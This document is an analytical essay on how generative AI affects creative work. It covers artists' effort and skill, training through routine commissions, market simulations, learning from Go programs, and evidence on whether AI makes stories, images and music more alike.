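Artists who used AI reached an average score of 53 within 15 minutes, while those who worked without it took an hour. The AI users' pictures then improved slowly, and by 60 minutes further work made no measurable difference. Pictures made without AI kept improving until about two hours. Among artists who used the full 150 minutes, the difference in quality between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

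Most artists worked on their first picture until time ran out, but with AI available, many stopped after about an hour. Access to AI cut the average time by 24 minutes, and 77% of the artists spent less time. Average quality rose slightly, but this too could be chance. About 64% scored higher than on their first picture. Most of the 36% who scored lower had also spent less time, though some would have scored lower anyway, since few people do equally well twice.

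Chen and colleagues describe the shorter sessions as a loss of motivation, but their data suggest that the artists cared about quality as much as before. An artist was about 3 percentage points more likely to stop when the picture had improved by 10 points less in the previous 15 minutes, and this relationship was nearly the same with and without AI. AI-assisted pictures stopped improving sooner, which seems to be why the sessions were shorter.

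The researchers call this flattening mathematically inevitable if excellent work still takes as long as before. Suppose an excellent picture scores 90 and takes 150 minutes. An artist who reaches 53 after an hour gains an average of 4.1 points every ten minutes after that. If AI brings her to 53 in 15 minutes but the excellent picture still takes 150, she gains only 2.7 points every ten minutes for the rest of the work, so she has less reason to continue. But if AI also let her reach 90 in 75 minutes, she would gain 6.2 points every ten minutes and have more reason to continue.

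In HKU Bulletin's *Artists' Dilemma* (2026), Gong says that generative AI "is not going to help get the best output". The experiment doesn't clearly support this. When artists had access to AI, a larger share of their pictures were high quality and a smaller share were poor. However, 150 minutes may be too short to make a picture that other illustrators would study for years. The artists were also young (23 on average), and only about a quarter had ever held a full-time job in art or design. The experiment also can't show whether illustrators would use the time they save to take on a second commission or to attempt a more difficult picture.

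### Whether AI makes people care less

People may also try less hard because the work means less to them. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people, in which creators felt less motivated by AI-assisted work, saw less of themselves in it, and felt more guilt, shame and disgust. But someone who feels less attached to a work may still finish it to a high standard.

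Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment involving a small creative task. Researchers showed 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands three slogans about drinking more water. They told half the participants that a marketing professional had written the slogans and the other half that AI had. Everyone could then propose a slogan of their own, and about 26% did. The share was 3.4 percentage points lower, a drop of about an eighth, among those who thought AI had written the examples. People who believe a machine can produce endless slogans may reasonably conclude that nobody needs theirs, so the drop may not reflect a loss of interest in creating.

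AI can also make people bolder. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes research on musicians who thought they were improvising with an AI, even when a hidden person was responding. The musicians worried less about other people's judgement and took more creative risks.

We can't tell from counts of finished works which of these effects is stronger. On Pixiv, Kim and colleagues found that the most productive 1% of illustrators posted about 15% less after the AI generator appeared, while the least productive half posted about 7% more. Illustrators who post less may be discouraged, or they may be spending longer on each picture. Kim and colleagues suggest that the increase among the least productive may come from people who use AI for sketches or details.

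### How routine work pays for training

Bertram's argument about apprenticeship depends on how people pay for years of practice. Suppose an illustrator needs 10,000 hours of practice before she can do outstanding work. If routine commissions pay her to draw 25 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, she reaches that total in eight years. If she has to earn her living in a café and can draw only eight hours a week, it takes her 25 years, and she may well give up before then.

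AI could weaken this training even if the commissions continue. An illustrator who generates a book cover in an hour may earn as much as before but gets less practice at drawing. The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that drawing skill may matter less when artists use AI. Among artists who worked without AI both times, those who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation was only 0.13 among those who used AI for the second picture. If skilled artists have little advantage, beginners have less reason to practise. But the artists had only 30 minutes to learn the tool, and the advantage of skill might return as they got used to it.

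Learners also need good work to study. In November 2022 the art website DeviantArt introduced an image generator and began to include members' art in AI training data by default. Lin estimates in *Hiding From Generative AI* that after that, digital artists who didn't use AI published 21% fewer works on the site, relative to craft artists. Some of the missing works may exist unpublished, but other artists can't learn from them.

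AI can also teach. *Artly* (2026), a study of AI feedback for digital artists, cites research in which such feedback helped designers spot mistakes. A beginner who can't afford art school might benefit a great deal. Nobody knows yet whether this makes up for lost paid practice, because image generators good enough to compete with illustrators have existed only since 2022. A good test would be to follow beginners for a decade and record how many find paid work, how long they continue and how good they become.

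### The vanishing middle

Makers who are still learning are often in the middle of the market, and that middle disappears in a simulation by Zhang and Zhang. Fifty human creators and three AI models sell to 1,000 consumers over 200 periods. AI work costs 5% as much as human work, but its quality can't exceed 65% of the human level. Human creators can carry on, learn new skills, adopt AI or leave.

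Suppose AI makes a picture of quality 65 for $5, and human illustrators charge $100. An illustrator whose pictures rate 70 has to persuade customers that five extra points are worth $95. One whose pictures rate 100 offers 35 extra points for the same $95. Illustrators who are only slightly better than AI therefore struggle to cover their costs.

In the simulation, human creators almost disappear between periods 40 and 60. The market then partly recovers, with about 18% of the original number of creators surviving. The survivors have less technical skill and more creative skill than before.

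Zhang and Zhang searched for settings under which some humans would survive and penalised those that led to early extinction, so the 18% is not a forecast. They also assumed that AI's creative skill improves much more slowly than its technical skill. If AI's quality limit rises, makers who are safe today could become the new middle. The experiments with fine-tuned writing models suggest this is possible.

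Labour-market figures show no general collapse so far. After late 2022, pay in the artistic occupations most exposed to language models did not clearly fall relative to pay in less exposed ones. Some estimates suggest that employment grew more slowly, but others don't, and working hours changed more clearly than pay. Artists mostly reported using AI for early work such as finding ideas and writing drafts, which doesn't look like machines replacing finished work.

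These figures could still hide a drop in the number of middle-income artists. If ten artists each earn $40,000, and later five earn $20,000 and five earn $60,000, average pay hasn't changed. Clients can also stop giving small jobs to beginners long before average pay falls. The measure of exposure concerns language models, so it may be a poor guide to how much illustrators compete with image generators.

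### Would AI-made B-movies train directors?

The history of film gives more reason for hope about training. According to Scientific American, cheap production helps more people get started, as B-movies did for Coppola and Scorsese. A studio could hire an unknown director because a cheap film put little money at risk. The director earned a wage, had to finish the film and then found out what audiences thought of it.

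AI changes who gets this practice. A B-movie with a crew of 30 gave 30 people experience. One person can make an AI film alone, so 30 people would each have to make one to match that. That could happen, since none of them would need a studio's money. But while they could practise planning a story, choosing between versions and editing, they wouldn't learn to direct actors or light a set.

The B-movie argument therefore works best for arts that depend mostly on good judgement. It works less well for drawing or playing the violin, which also require trained hands. It doesn't apply at all to someone who uploads a thousand generated videos without watching them. The examples are also selective, because we remember the directors who went on to better films and forget those who didn't.

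Cheap work can also help people who don't make it. For centuries after the invention of printing, British readers bought ballads and small books of stories for pennies, and these inspired writers from Shakespeare to Coleridge. A reader can get a good idea from a bad story whoever wrote it, so AI-written stories could offer the same benefit.

### Can AI-made work inspire people?

The best-documented case of people learning from a machine's work comes from the board game Go. After AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, other programs stronger than any human soon appeared. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used an AI program to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's best move,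 and measured novelty by how early each game departed from every earlier game in the database.

The quality of play in Go changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply, and players began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before the new programs, a novel move lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.09 points. The 60% of moves that differed from the program's first choice also improved, as did replies to moves the program would not have played, so the players had not simply memorised its choices.

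*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025), a later study of 118,348 games played since 1600, suggests that the burst of novelty was brief. The mix of opening moves changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level. No new family of openings appeared, whereas players had transformed openings in the early twentieth century. Both studies could be right if AI mainly led players to new variations within familiar openings.

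The gain in skill may have lasted longer. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. When this dependence is strong, a single move can affect several fights at once. By this measure, professionals now keep games more complex than they did before AlphaGo. Complexity peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a high level. But the increase began around 2008, so AlphaGo can't explain all of it.

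*Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) finds that online chess players who have had more AI feedback collectively use a narrower range of openings, so strong chess programs don't always encourage exploration.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested when people keep using a strategy that a machine discovered. Participants chose routes through a network to collect points. The best strategy was accepting early losses to reach larger rewards later. Only one of 600 people in the all-human groups discovered it. In 15 other groups, the first of five generations included three machine players that had learned the strategy. In nine of those groups, people were still using it in the last generation, when no machines remained.

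Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can last if people would rarely find it themselves, can learn it and can see that it works better. Participants in their experiment could see earlier players' scores, and 87% chose to learn from the highest scorer available. Art has no agreed score, so artists could misjudge which of a machine's ideas are worth copying.

Some people copy too much from AI. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who used the image generator Midjourney to find design ideas often copied details from its images. Their designs were less original than those of people who used Google Image Search or no aid. *Artly* cites two other studies in which AI didn't make people more creative. Participants in one of them thought it had helped with inspiration, so feeling inspired is weak evidence of better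 work.

Working artists may get more from AI. A study of 415,906 digital paintings, described by HKU Bulletin, linked AI use to more creative subjects but not to a more creative visual style. The artist's reputation and a radical visual style had the most influence on sales, so these buyers rewarded a kind of originality that AI use did not seem to increase.

One painter did find a new direction in a machine's mistake. *AI-Experiment* (2026) describes a model trained on the paintings of Hans Furer, who regularly used plain backgrounds. The model filled the backgrounds with crowded patterns that were not in the training paintings. Furer found them interesting and began experimenting with wild backgrounds in later paintings. Farrell doubted that AI often makes useful errors, and this one became useful only because a painter with his own style saw value in it.

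## Are works becoming more alike?

A model's mistake inspired Hans Furer to paint wild backgrounds, which were new to his work. If thousands of painters took the same idea from the same model, each might paint better pictures than before, but the pictures would look more alike. This is homogenisation, in which works become more alike even if each is no worse on its own. Premise 5 of the crowding-out argument is that AI has this effect and so leaves less variety to select from.

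### How works can improve while the set narrows

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) gives an example from interior design. A mirror opposite a window makes a room brighter. If every designer puts one there, most rooms improve, but they start to look the same.

To measure how alike texts are, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar content should get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers compare these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

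Suppose a model describes each story with only two numbers, one for how much it concerns space travel and one for how much it concerns family. Three stories have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The similarity of the first two is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The other two pairs score 0 and 0.6, so the average is 0.47. If the writer of the family story follows an AI tool's suggestion to set it on a spaceship, its vector becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the average rises to 0.79. The change may improve the story, but someone who reads only that story can't tell that the set has narrowed. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few of them have a meaning this clear.

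### The short-story experiment

The best-known evidence is Doshi and Hauser's 2024 paper, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone. The others could ask GPT-4 for three-sentence story ideas, with some allowed one idea and some up to five, and most did. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

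Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Usefulness ratings, which included whether the story could become a publishable book, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Before writing, everyone took a short creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from one another as possible. People with low scores gained the most from AI, while those with high scores gained almost nothing.

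Doshi and Hauser then compared each story with the average of the others in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity was 0.87 points higher among writers offered one idea, and 0.72 points higher among those offered five, than among people who worked alone. The scores of people who worked alone spanned 8.1 points, so these increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Wan and Kalman describe them as 10.7% and 8.9% increases in similarity, which makes the effect sound much larger. Stories by writers offered AI ideas were also closer to those ideas, which suggests that the ideas anchored the writers.

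Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using AI, but together the writers produce a narrower range of stories. The experiment tested only very short stories by people who weren't chosen for their writing ability, and every AI idea on a given topic came from the same prompt.

### Is the model or the prompt to blame?

Wan and Kalman suspected that Doshi and Hauser's prompts had made the stories more alike. When they ran one of those prompts 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then created ten AI personas, including a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean, and had each write 30 plots. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 83. People who used these plots wrote stories as varied as those of people who worked alone.

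This follow-up had only 97 stories, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the stories by people given one plot were, if anything, more varied than the unaided ones, so the small sample may not fully explain the result. The personas may not fully explain it either, because they ran on a newer model, GPT-4o, and each wrote its plots in a single batch, which makes it easier for a model to avoid repeating itself. Most people who ask a chatbot for a story idea probably don't invent a persona first.

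In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with newer models. Participants wrote very short stories or proposed imaginative explanations for strange events, such as stars vanishing from the sky one by one. People working alone suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. Three of the AI's answers all involved a sheet or wave of dark matter.

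The AI's own answers improved quality the most but were also the most alike. Variety was much greater when the AI suggested ideas and people wrote the final text. Compared with work done without AI, the explanations then varied more and the stories slightly less. Using five models and many personas also preserved more variety in most cases.

Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for how variety changes as more people use AI. If a share *x* of makers use it, the average difference between two works is

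(1 − *x*)²*D_H* + *x*²*D_A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*D_HA*,

where *D_H* is the average difference between two human works, *D_A* between two AI-assisted works, and *D_HA* between one of each. Suppose these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7.

| Share of makers using AI | Average difference between works |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

Variety rises at first because AI adds an unfamiliar kind of work, as happened in the stock-image market Goldberg and Lam studied. Variety then falls once that kind of work dominates.

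The average difference between works can also fall without anyone losing a choice. If 100 AI-made works join 100 human-made works on sale, the average falls from 0.60 to 0.58, but all the original works are still available. People have less to choose from only if makers switch to AI or leave the field, or if the new works make the old ones harder to find.

### When the measure misleads

Cosine similarity can also change for reasons unrelated to content. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 long Reddit comments to various lengths. With one older embedding model, the average similarity was 0.904 for the first ten words of each comment and 0.968 for the first 150, although the authors and topics were the same.

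An earlier study by Liu found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' comments changed far less. But when Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between the two groups remained. Answers on two technical Stack Exchange sites also seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT, but only because they had grown longer. After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found no sign that ChatGPT had made posts on either platform more alike.

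The short-story experiment mostly passes this test. Liu and Shu remeasured its stories with three other embedding models, and the AI-assisted stories were more alike each time. The effect was smaller and less certain when they controlled for length with the older model.

However, one common correction reversed the result. It subtracts the average vector from every story's vector, then scales the remainder to a standard length. AI-assisted stories were closer to the average, so their remainders were short, and scaling magnified the small differences between them. Liu and Shu therefore regard the reversal as an error caused by the method. The original effect returned when they measured distances without scaling.

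### Has published work converged?

Laboratory tasks give everyone the same assignment, while authors and artists choose their own subjects and discard work they dislike. Evidence from published work is therefore more relevant but less consistent.

Online petitions seem to have become more alike. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) finds that access to an AI writing tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23%. Liu and Shu list this study among those exposed to the length problem, because the tool may also have changed the petitions' length.

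Academic writing shows a smaller change, and AI is an unlikely cause. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from a leading conference on how people use computers. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began before ChatGPT existed and ended when AI use was probably at its highest.

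*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines wording and ideas separately in 61,565 computer programs that people published on Kaggle, a website where contestants compete to solve the same data problem. Since ChatGPT's release, the programs have grown more alike in wording, but Burtch found no similar change in how they approach the problem. Many programs need an arbitrary number called a random seed, and by May 2026 about 92% of those that set one used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

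Burtch's explanation is that contestants choose the approach themselves and leave the details to AI. By the same logic, novelists who plan their own plots and let AI write the sentences would produce similar prose but different stories. If they also ask AI for the plot, their stories may become more alike too. Kaggle's rankings reward contestants for finding a better approach than their rivals, but novelists may have less reason to be different.

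The closest evidence on published art is Zhou, Lee and Gu's *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (2025), which compared artists on an online platform who had adopted AI with similar artists who hadn't. A smaller share of the adopters' images were novel, but the adopters released so many more images that they contributed more novel ones in total. For example, an artist who goes from two novel images out of ten to four out of 40 makes twice as many novel images, even though the share that are novel has halved. AI seemed to help these artists find new ideas only by raising their output.

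This result supports the rival view if people can find the four novel images among the 40. If they can't, the other 36 are part of the congestion that premise 3 describes.

### What models write when asked for fiction

For novels and songs, researchers know more about what AI models produce than about whether the works on sale have grown more alike. *StoryScope* (2026), an analysis of 61,608 stories, finds that AI stories state their themes more openly, tie up causes more neatly and follow chronological order more strictly than human stories, which vary more in structure. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), popular Chinese models were given the same openings of novels and continued them with very similar plots, often about a hero who sets out and defeats an enemy.

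One cause of the sameness may be post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that continues text into a helpful assistant. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) finds that this stage reduces the variety of themes, emotions and styles in a model's fiction. If so, the sameness comes partly from how companies train their models, which they could change.

*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) found the opposite. Its AI-generated fiction was generally more varied within each genre than fiction by people. The most varied AI texts came from detailed prompts that included an individual biography. This agrees with Wan and Kalman's finding that varied prompts help. Like other results based on cosine similarity, though, it could be sensitive to text length.

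AI-made music can also drift towards the mainstream. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) found that the music generator Mureka's versions of five out of six regional genres were closer to pop and rock than real recordings of those genres were. Opera and ghazals (a form of sung poetry) made by another generator, Suno, were closer to real pop than to real examples of their own genres. Listeners who know these genres only through AI could get a poor idea of what makes them distinctive.

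None of this research compares novels or songs released in 2021 with those released in 2026. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* studies published novels, but its phrase-matching measures how much they share with older books, not with one another. A better test would compare passages of equal length from the same genres before and after AI became common.

### "Visual elevator music"

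In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one AI model draw a picture from a sentence. A second model described the picture in at most 50 words, and the first model drew a new picture from that description. The researchers ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 varied starting sentences, at seven levels of randomness, for 700 runs in total.

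One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents for a fragile peace deal and ended with a luxurious red room. The final images fell into 12 groups, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Other pairs of models also converged on stock scenes. The researchers called the results "visual elevator music". A sorting algorithm determined the number of groups, and some are broad, including one for landscapes and animals. The images therefore varied more than one might expect from 12 groups.

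In *‘Visual elevator music’*, Elgammal (2026) treats the experiment as a test of what AI preserves when nobody intervenes. Short descriptions inevitably lose detail. If each round kept 95% of what was distinctive about a picture, only 0.6% would remain after 100 rounds. The models then fill the gaps with familiar scenery.

Elgammal accepts that most people don't use AI this way, but still concludes that cultural stagnation is "already happening". The experiment can't show that, because a closed loop leaves out most of what people do with culture. The loop passes on every picture, however dull, without any selection. Artists can discard dull pictures, return to the original, borrow from something they saw elsewhere, or make something different because audiences are bored.

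Stories passed along a chain of people can converge too. When people retell a story from memory, one after another, it drifts towards what they find familiar. Hintze and colleagues note that people keep more variety when they can respond to one another, and suggest that the lack of such feedback may explain much of the convergence in their loop.

But human choice doesn't always prevent narrowing. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, studied 130,882 images from Artbreeder, a website where people use AI to remix one another's pictures. Each of its 368 "remix parties" began with a single image. As a party went on, the images became less novel and each remix made smaller changes. People who all start from one picture may soon exhaust its possibilities, though, and a new party starts from a different one.

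### When AI assists and when it replaces

Whether less variety slows progress depends on what else AI changes. In Henrich's model, a craft needs exp(α/β − 0.577) learners to hold steady, where β is the spread of results. With α = 7 and β = 1, that is about 616 learners. If β falls by a fifth and nothing else changes, the number rises to about 3,540.

But AI may also lower α, the typical shortfall in copying. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI lowers both α and β, and that both fall further when it replaces makers than when it only assists them. The table applies the reductions from two of their examples to the same craft. The last column shows how average skill changes in each round with 1,000 learners.

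| Effect of AI | α | β | Learners needed | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7 | 1 | 616 | +0.5 |
| Assists, first example | 5.6 | 0.95 | 204 | +1.5 |
| Replaces, first example | 3.5 | 0.5 | 616 | +0.2 |
| Assists, second example | 5.6 | 0.5 | about 41,000 | −1.9 |
| Replaces, second example | 4.9 | 0.25 | about 180 million | −3.0 |

In the first example, progress is three times as fast with AI assistance as without AI. In the second, assistance turns progress into decline, even though it makes the craft easier to learn by the same amount as in the first. Assistance is better than replacement in both examples, but whether it is better than no AI depends on how much it narrows the results. Zhong and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate their model, which they acknowledge lacks strong empirical support.

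The studies of similarity don't provide the missing numbers, because β measures differences in skill, not in content. Ten equally good novels can be completely different. The short-story experiment comes closer, since it also measured quality. The gap between more and less creative writers shrank because the less creative ones improved, while the others did about as well as before. But a fall in β would also make exceptional results rarer, and the experiment doesn't clearly show that.

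In their simulations, replacement spreads when people copy habits from anyone in the population, because each person who adopts it benefits immediately. Assistance can still win through group selection, in which people adopt the habits of more successful groups, but a group that uses AI only for help needs time to pull ahead before replacement reaches it. Assistance won only when at least about 85–90% of people's opportunities to copy a habit were within their own group.

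A magazine that refuses AI-written stories, as *Clarkesworld* does, creates a boundary of this kind for its writers. But boundaries can also keep out good examples. If 1,000 learners split into three equal groups that never study one another's work, each group has about 333 people, which is too few to sustain a craft that needs 616 learners.

### Can standard forms spread ideas?

In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) argues that some uniformity helps ideas cross between fields. When AI puts work from different fields into similar forms, outsiders can understand it and combine it with their own. A screenwriter could take the structure of a Western, add characters from a science-fiction epic and use AI to blend the dialogue. Ghafouri predicts that variety will first fall and then recover as people make new combinations, but only if they treat AI's output as raw material rather than simply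 accepting it.

Suppose ten fields have ten ideas each. There are 4,500 ways to pair ideas from different fields, but specialist language keeps people from trying more than 10% of them, or 450. Now suppose AI narrows each field to six ideas, leaving 1,620 possible pairs. If common forms let people try half of these, they will try 810, more than before, but if they still try only 10%, they will try 162.

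Music history gives this argument some support. Mozart and Beethoven could build on earlier string quartets partly because the quartet was a standard form, but they supplied their own musical ideas. Burtch's programmers similarly share common wording but vary their approaches. But people who all explain the vanishing stars with dark matter have lost some of the ideas they might have combined. Ghafouri offers a framework and predictions but no evidence that the recovery has begun.

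### Narrowing before AI

Culture may have been narrowing long before generative AI. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues this in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Our overfitted century*, pointing to film sequels and to book covers, brand names and even faces that look alike. He compares culture to an "overfitted" model, one tuned so closely to past data that it copes badly with anything new. Film studios study what sold before, social media feeds measure every click, and makers adjust to both. ChatGPT was three years old when Hoel wrote, so in this account AI accelerates a trend it didn't start.

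Hoel admits that a handful of images can't prove the case, and sequels are easier to remember than the original films released at the same time. But his argument is a reason to be wary of simple comparisons of culture before and after 2022. If book covers were already becoming more alike each year, they would look more alike in 2026 even if AI had no effect. Liu and Shu found that Reddit comments by conservatives and liberals grew more alike between 2019 and 2022, then stopped converging before ChatGPT appeared.

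If Hoel is right, removing AI wouldn't restore the lost variety, because studios and feeds would still reward whatever worked last time. Hoel proposes that people form small, partly closed cultural circles where strange ideas have time to develop. Zhong and colleagues' simulations also support keeping groups partly separate, though for a different reason.
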